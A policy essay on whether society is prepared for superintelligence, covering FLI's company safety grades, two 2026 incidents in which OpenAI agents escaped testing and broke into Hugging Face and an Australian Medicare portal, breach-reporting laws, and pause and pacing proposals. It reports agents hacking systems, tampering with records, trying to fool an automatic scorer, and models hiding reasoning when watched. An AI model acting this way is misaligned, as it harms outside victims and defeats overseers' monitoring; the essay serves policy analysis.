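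A ban on superintelligence would not stop people from learning, either, because they could go on using existing AI. But those lessons may be less useful for superintelligence, where they would matter most. At present, people can often tell when a model has given a bad answer, and developers train it accordingly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that this kind of oversight breaks down once AI can do things that people no longer understand.

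### What would show that a society is prepared

Campaigners seldom say what evidence would convince them that society is prepared, which can make their claim hard to test.

Some tests could help show how prepared society is. One group of researchers could secretly train a harmful goal into a model and have a second group look for it. If the second group reliably found the goal in each new generation of models, that would be progress on control. A regulator could show that it can delay a leading company's release within weeks and that the company complies. AI developers, cloud providers and officials could rehearse finding and stopping thousands of rogue agents within hours. Another test could be whether financial support reaches workers within a month of mass layoffs.

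Speed matters in each case. A regulator that needs a year to assess a model may cope when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, but fail when it doubles every four. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A prepared government would have decided beforehand how to respond.

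Passing these tests would show that a society was ready for AI somewhat stronger than today's. It could not prove readiness for superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and so can't be used in a test. Anyone who insists on proof of readiness for superintelligence is arguing for a permanent ban and should defend it as one. Failing the tests would be more informative, because if companies and governments can't stop today's agents in a rehearsal, there is little reason to expect them to stop more capable ones in an emergency.

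## How prepared companies and governments are

Nobody has held a full rehearsal in which companies and officials track down thousands of rogue AI agents, but two incidents in 2026 were unplanned tests. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website in June, and hundreds more broke into Hugging Face in July. Both left dated records of who noticed the problem, whom they told and how long each step took. These records are better evidence of preparedness than forecasts, although they come from a single AI company.

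### The companies' grades

The most systematic outside assessment of AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, one of the campaign groups. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and the institute averaged the results. The reviewers used American school grades, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table compares the new scores with those from the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

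| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F |
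| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Of the seven companies in both editions, six improved slightly and xAI got much worse, so the average score rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. FLI changed its indicators between the editions, which makes small differences meaningless, but the companies clearly didn't improve much overall. Meanwhile, the length of task that AI can complete grows eightfold in a year, by the faster estimates.

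The overall grade is a poor guide to whether a company is ready for superintelligence. Only four of the 37 indicators concern existential safety, which roughly means having a credible plan to keep control of AI that matches or surpasses people. Another 19 cover information sharing and AI's current harms, so a company could raise its grade a good deal just by publishing more. Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. FLI's summary gives C- as the upper limit for that domain, but the highest grade on its scorecard is a D+.

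The reviewers' findings are more useful than the grades, because outsiders can check many of them against the companies' own documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of these frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, can halt a deployment.

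The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### How far to trust the grades

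FLI calls the panel independent. Its members include respected academics, but several have taken sides in the debate. Krueger founded Evitable, Stuart Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these three graded more harshly than the rest.

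One harsh reviewer could not have changed the grade much. If one of the seven had given Anthropic zero for existential safety, the average of the other six would be about a sixth higher than the published one, which would raise a D+ to a C- at most. If three reviewers had given zero, the other four could have averaged as much as a B-. So bias on the panel might explain why the best companies got a D+ instead of a much better grade, but only if several members shared that bias and gave extremely low scores because of it.

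Missing information probably matters more. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer FLI's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and took the last four places. A company may have good safeguards and decline to describe them to a group that campaigns against its business. Mistral told AFP that FLI's framework does not suit its approach. It publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so it would be unable to enforce some of the controls that FLI looks for. That complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. The scores also don't certify that any particular model is safe to use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

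The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio, offers a broader check on the panel's pessimism, though it does not grade companies. Its contributors found that technical safeguards were improving but still had serious gaps. They also warned that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which makes tests before release less reliable. Bengio has signed FLI's statements, so the report isn't wholly separate from the campaign, but its contributors disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

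FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect either OpenAI incident. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and advised it to evaluate the risks of using new models internally before staff used them widely. Later events supported this advice. Axios reported the grades on 7 July, the day before the main phase of the Hugging Face attack began.

### Nine days in July

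OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. It had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The test environment was supposed to be closed, but the agents reached the internet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they attacked Hugging Face from 8 July, most intensely between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

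Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The intrusion had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

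OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert led OpenAI staff to start investigating on 19 July. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found, and learned that it had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised only then that it was investigating the same attack. It announced its role on 21 July.

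OpenAI learned what its own agents had done nine days after the most intense phase began and 12 days after the main attack began. By then the attack had been over for a week. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but it gives a flattering picture of OpenAI, because the victim had already stopped the attack, investigated it and disclosed it publicly.

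The activity that led to the breach began in May, and OpenAI later found that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training. The company conceded in its 26 August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini concluded from the report that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

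The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. It corrected OpenAI's initial claim, made in July, that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This shows that a company's first explanation of an accident can be wrong even when the company has every record, which is a good argument for outside investigators. But OpenAI invited METR and Redwood and asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July.

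### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Australian case took far longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the safeguards of the public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

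Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The gap is 84 days, or 83 in Australian time, because it was already early on 19 June there when the agent got in. The Australian government has since released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of what happened in between. The table compares the two incidents.

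| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack or access began | 8 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | During the attack | Apparently never, until OpenAI wrote |
| OpenAI identified the breach | 20 July, after 12 days | By 12 August, after 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 29 days later |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September, about two weeks after OpenAI wrote |

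OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, which reflects poor monitoring. Its security team found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, and that review probably began because Hugging Face had caught intruders in its own systems in July. Without Hugging Face's discovery, OpenAI might never have known about the Medicare breach.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach and only had to report it. It may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had taken. It finally reported the breach by email, at 2.42 am, to a public address for tips about security flaws. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week earlier, and OpenAI had still not formally informed the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost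 of a news report. OpenAI later apologised. It told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The government was slow too. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on the fifth day and told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after nine days.

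Officials caused only nine of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it, so OpenAI is mostly to blame for the delay. But nine days is still a long time in an emergency. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If that figure is even roughly right, checking the inbox once a day is too slow, because an attacker who found the same flaw could have used it before anyone at Services Australia had read the warning.

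### Whom a company has to tell

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Some other places now require companies to report such breaches.

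The strictest duties are in the EU. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026, require the developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which gives a developer five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If Australia had had the same rule and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, but it wrote on 10 September.

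California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and neither OpenAI breach did. The law also covers models that deceive their own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach tampered with records of what they had done, and lawyers could dispute whether that meets these conditions. The Medicare breach would almost certainly have fallen outside the law.

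New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute is one of the world's most capable government testing bodies, but it tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release.

Australia is changing its law. On 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and promised a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. Reuters reported that he would introduce the legislation in 2027. For now, a company whose agent broke into another Australian website would not have to tell anyone.

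It is also unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any existing law. HeadTopics reports that it did not, but also that the Australian Federal Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. So neither the police nor a court has examined the question. Hacking laws usually require that a person meant to gain access, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. The Australian government is considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm, which would not require proof of intent.

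### Whether officials could act in time

The American government has shown it can quickly delay a model's release. By 12 June it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV. The government then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed what the model could do, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI complied, then released the model to the public on 9 July.

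These interventions count against any claim that governments are helpless. Officials delayed two leading companies within weeks, without a special law on superintelligence, and both companies obeyed. The weakness of the interventions is that they focused on release. By the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on OpenAI's unreleased prototype had already started attacking Hugging Face. A check before release could not have prevented this, because the danger arose during testing inside the company. The same would be true of an AI system that got out of control while helping to build its successor. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but the companies assess those risks themselves.

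It is harder to judge how governments would handle an actual loss of control, because they would probably keep detailed plans secret, as they do for terrorism. Public documents give only hints. The British government's 2023 National Risk Register, for example, classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure such as antibiotic resistance, and not as one of the sudden emergencies whose likelihood and impact it rates. Britain may still have an unpublished plan.

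The emails from Canberra are more informative, because they record what officials did when a real warning arrived. Analysts at Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre worked on the problem overnight once they knew of it. The failure came earlier, because OpenAI had no agreed person to contact and the agency had no rule for passing a warning about a rogue AI agent straight to the people responsible. Both problems are easy to fix. Albanese's government has said its new AI standards, due by the end of 2026, will set a proper route for such warnings.

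In October, a committee of the Australian parliament recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. An expert inside OpenAI could have told the government in August what the company's security team knew, if the company had shared it. The training condition would give Australia limited power, because a company that disliked it could train its models in another country.

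### Support for people who lose their jobs

Several indicators are relevant to whether governments are ready for large job losses, but none was designed for an intelligence explosion. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, capacity for innovation, and regulation. Rich countries score highest, and the United States is near the top. But much of what the index measures helps countries adopt AI, and rapid adoption may also speed up job losses.

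Unemployment insurance is a more direct test. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but in recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received them. Many of the others had not worked long enough, had used up their entitlement or never applied. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic put millions out of work within weeks. By the end of March, Congress had approved an extra payment of $600 a week, but some states' computer systems couldn't cope with the claims and many people waited months for their money.

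If AI put people out of work as suddenly as the pandemic did, unemployment benefits would probably be delayed as they were in 2020. Most of the jobs lost in 2020 came back, but jobs lost to AI may not, and 26 weeks of benefits can't solve that problem. If AI replaces people gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the existing system may cope badly but would have time to improve. Campaigners who say that society is not ready for mass unemployment are therefore right about a sudden shock, at least in the United States, though it is still uncertain whether the shock will be sudden.

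### The case that the system worked

The incidents of 2026 can also support a much more reassuring view. Hugging Face stopped hundreds of AI agents, partly with AI of its own. The damage in both cases was small. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself and reported it, though no Australian law required it to. It shut down the prototype, restricted access to it and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR called this "an excellent precedent". By November, less than two months after Albanese made the breach public, his government had promised a regulator. People made mistakes, found them and began to fix them before anyone got hurt, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think societies learn to manage a technology.

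Much of this is right, and campaigners who cite the breaches as proof that nobody can control AI go too far. The agents did not resist when people shut them down, and they pursued narrow goals, such as passing a test or finding figures on medical spending.

But luck also played a part, because Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team and the skill to use AI against the intruders. Services Australia, which serves most of the Australian population, apparently did not notice its intruder, and many hospitals and local councils have weaker defences than either. OpenAI also did not publish everything readily. According to Fortune (2026), three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, AI executives were publicly demanding more details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions. The full report took another month and left out the instructions that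 OpenAI had given the agents.

The claim that companies and governments were unprepared for the agents of 2026 is therefore well supported by dated records and by OpenAI's admission of the main failures. It is less certain whether they are preparing fast enough for stronger systems. OpenAI says it now has better monitoring, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that staff can stop training if a model goes online when it shouldn't. Outsiders do not yet have results showing how well these measures work.

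The claim that companies are unprepared for superintelligence depends much more on opinion. Seven people, some of them campaigners, gave the Ds and Fs for existential safety by judging plans for systems that do not exist. Their judgement is plausible, since a company that took 12 days to trace an attack by its own agents would have had little chance against agents trying to hide. But the two breaches can't show how much better the safeguards would need to be.

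OpenAI looks worse than its rivals here partly because it searched billions of old runs and disclosed what it found. A company that kept poor records and never searched them would have no embarrassing timeline to explain. This is a reason to be suspicious of the lack of similar reports from the companies at the bottom of FLI's table, and a reason for reporting laws to penalize companies more for failing to report problems than for disclosing them. The Australian review leaned toward this approach, and companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

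## Bans, pauses, delays and speed limits

Anyone who concludes from the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches that companies and governments are unprepared still has to decide what to restrict, and the proposals range from a permanent ban to a two-week wait. Two of the newest came from AI companies on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would slow AI self-improvement. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how capable AI may become relative to people.

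The main proposals differ in what has to stop, for how long, and what would allow it to start again.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Development of superintelligence | Permanently | Only a new law |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training and improvement of systems above 10^25 operations | No fixed term | Comprehensive federal regulation |
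| FLI's prohibition | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training of the most powerful general systems | No fixed term | Methods of making AI safe, and democratic control |
| AI Futures Project's plan | All new training at first, then rapid progress | About two years for the halt; superintelligence waits until 2040 | Agreed rules for training, and later proof of alignment |
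| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days for each model | The end of the wait |
| OpenAI's limit | Progress past a capability threshold | No fixed term | Proof of adequate safeguards |

None of these proposals would take away today's chatbots. As Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, people could go on using ChatGPT and Claude even if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow. But the proposals would treat the next generation of models very differently. FLI's prohibition would still allow a company to train a model that matched people at every task, while PauseAI's treaty would forbid any model more powerful than the present ones.

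Even MIRI, the most pessimistic of the groups, has drafted a treaty that is formally temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would hold back superintelligence "until such a time as it can be developed safely". MIRI expects that to take decades, so in practice its treaty is closer to a ban than a pause.

### The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

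In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a more hopeful one, *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. The group recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict that it will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios, in *First look*, that a delay "gives society more time to prepare", which is also the campaigners' argument about readiness.

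*A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length, sets out these steps:

1. The United States and China agree to a temporary halt, and each publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. All new training runs stop worldwide. Data centres may still run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference, and inspectors check that they do nothing else.
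3. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime of "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.
4. Each country builds its new data centres within its rival's military reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each destroys its own computers to keep the other from capturing them.
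5. The American government pays people a "Citizen's Dividend" as AI takes over their jobs.
6. Improving AI helps with alignment research, and people hand over control only once they are certain that the systems share their aims.

Semafor's *View* describes the halt as lasting a couple of years. A brief news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), also describes a second pause in the mid-2030s, when models have reached the level of human geniuses, to give alignment researchers time to catch up.

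Companies would publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who had the weights could run the model, easily remove its safeguards, and perhaps use it to start a secret intelligence explosion. In the scenario's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that beats the top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

The alternative is a lasting halt, which the group calls Plan S. The group's main objection is that treaties end. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and if a halt on AI collapsed after ten or twenty, the race would resume, possibly between countries with worse relations than they have today. A long halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed. The group would prefer Plan S if it thought the deal would last and if building stronger AI early on did little for safety.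 Its favourite versions of Plan S end in a careful restart, which makes them closer to the plan it prefers.

The objection about treaties also applies to Plan A, which depends on a treaty holding until 2040. In one respect Plan A would make a collapse more dangerous, because the two countries would be building data centres throughout the 2030s. If the deal fell apart in 2035, they would race with far more computing power than they have now. Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, inspectors can verify what data centres do, and each side can rely on the computers being destroyed. The scenario also has the American government acting in the best interests of the world, and Semafor's columnist compared it to a fairy tale.

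The group has since worked out what the United States could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

- A temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
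- An age limit, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- A cap on risk, with outside assessors inside each company estimating the chance of catastrophe.

The group would start with the halt, then move to either the minimum shares or the age limit, and end with the cap on risk. It considers the cap the best regime in principle but also the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse, because its numbers depend on judgement. Rules about computing power would bind every company equally.

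### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei had argued since September that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress would "still seem fast" and that people had to use the extra time wisely. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to spend that time on better day-to-day security and monitoring, alignment, methods of seeing what happens inside a model, and testing.

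His November essay turns this into a five-part outline for legislation, which Common Dreams (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it if it proved unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". A waiting period would limit the speed of self-improvement. Finally, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the testers could be public agencies or licensed private firms, and that they could stop training as well as release.

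Checks before internal use would address the weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed. An assessor outside OpenAI would have had to consider the danger before the agents started running, but could still have missed it.

The waiting period has attracted the most attention. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, giving people time to study it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised". Only that article reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

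Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for its own models as an experiment, exempting safety research. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027.

Amodei means the outline as a minimum. He would leave states free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

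In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a company's staff can continue their research during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

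Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 60-day waits would add 360 days if all research stopped during each one. In Gould and Bostock's model, the company loses only about a third of that time because the old model keeps doing most of the same work.

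Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to hold each model back for almost six months to gain a full year. They would probably have to wait longer, because each extra day of waiting gains less than the one before. The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit is at least three times as long as any wait Amodei suggests.

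This is only one model of a process that nobody has observed, and it covers only the waiting period. The delay might be much longer if a regulator blocked an AI model or a company could not meet a safety threshold. But the outline does not yet specify those thresholds, so the waiting period is the only part whose effect anyone can estimate.

### OpenAI's moving limit

Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. They therefore want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future,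 and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI proposes using a measure called perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. If a model gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model predicts two words and assigns the correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each word from four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI describes perplexity as the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

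Perplexity is hard to game by training on particular exam questions, as long as the text is new to the model. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Those gains account for much of what current models can do. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time beat people at predicting the next token. Taken literally, a limit relative to human perplexity would have stopped AI development before ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to use other tests to decide which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over people.

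The first threshold would depend mostly on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is already in doubt. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

The proposal does not say where the first threshold lies, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If the first threshold lies well above today's models, no company would have to stop for some time. If Astra has already reached it, OpenAI would have to stop improving its models until people could monitor them. Amodei's waiting period is modest, but companies would know how to comply with it.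 He also wants a law, whereas OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no particular role.

### Whether slowing down reduces the danger

The campaigners who want a ban had rejected pacing before either company published its terms. In September, Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, responded to the first calls for pacing with *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and leave the rest of AI development alone.

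Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Anthropic had been less dismissive earlier in the year, when it floated a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, according to Scientific American.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he and Miotti seem to agree on what a developer should do if superintelligence is uncontrollable, and disagree about whether it is. A simple calculation shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in two years without a delay, and researchers have a fixed chance p each year of finding a reliable way to control it. The chance that they find one within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The table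 gives the result for several delays.

| Yearly chance of success | No delay | 60-day wait per model (126 days' delay) | Two extra years | Ten extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% | 22% | 34% | 72% |
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Miotti is right that slowing down does nothing if the yearly chance is zero. At any other value he overstates his case, since a two-year delay at 10% would avert a good share of the danger. Amodei's waiting period also looks weak, never adding more than about five points in the table. The calculation assumes that researchers work equally well whether or not they have stronger AI to study, and it leaves out the chance that a less careful country uses the delay to catch up.

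People who favour pacing can be very pessimistic. To illustrate its cap on risk, the AI Futures Project supposed that racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good system of caps could reduce this to about 40%. The cap would be roughly 1% per company per month, which for three companies adds up to 40% in about 17 months. The group chose these figures only as an example, and admits that the cap is enormously high. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40% would be a huge improvement, but 40% is still far more than most people would accept when boarding a plane. American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

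Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver cannot see his own hand, and he advises stopping the car. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the second figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

The comparison works only if nobody can see the edge coming, because a driver who can see far enough ahead only needs to slow down. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, think nobody can see it at present. They argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models one by one would give companies a "stamp of approval" while they continued dangerously, Common Dreams reports. This is the best objection to Amodei's outline, because four of its five parts depend on someone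 being able to recognise a dangerous model, and the fifth, a waiting period, is short.

### What unpreparedness alone can justify

If society is unprepared for superintelligence, that is a reason to delay it until society is ready. Unpreparedness therefore supports restrictions that end when people are prepared, as FLI's prohibition, PauseAI's treaty, the plan for 2040 and Amodei's outline all would. It doesn't support a permanent ban, because someone who expects society to be ready in 2045 can't cite unpreparedness as a reason to forbid superintelligence in 2060.

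Supporters of a permanent ban must also assume that people will never be able to control superintelligence, or that they should not build it even if they could control it. The Sanders–Casar bill includes both a temporary pause, which follows from the lack of federal rules, and a permanent ban, which depends on this further assumption. Casar seems to rely on it when he says, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." But his bill would ban any AI that exceeds people in most domains, whether or not they could control it.

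A more cautious case for a permanent ban is that nobody can know today whether control is possible. Congress can repeal any law, so a "permanent" ban would last until legislators changed their minds. In practice, people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to persuade them to lift it. FLI's conditions place a similar burden on those people, but meeting the conditions is supposed to be enough to allow development. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the regulators might reasonably prefer the ban for that reason.

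OpenAI's limit also needs a further premise, but a weaker one. Altman and Brockman need only believe that control gets harder as the gap between AI and people grows, not that it ever becomes impossible.

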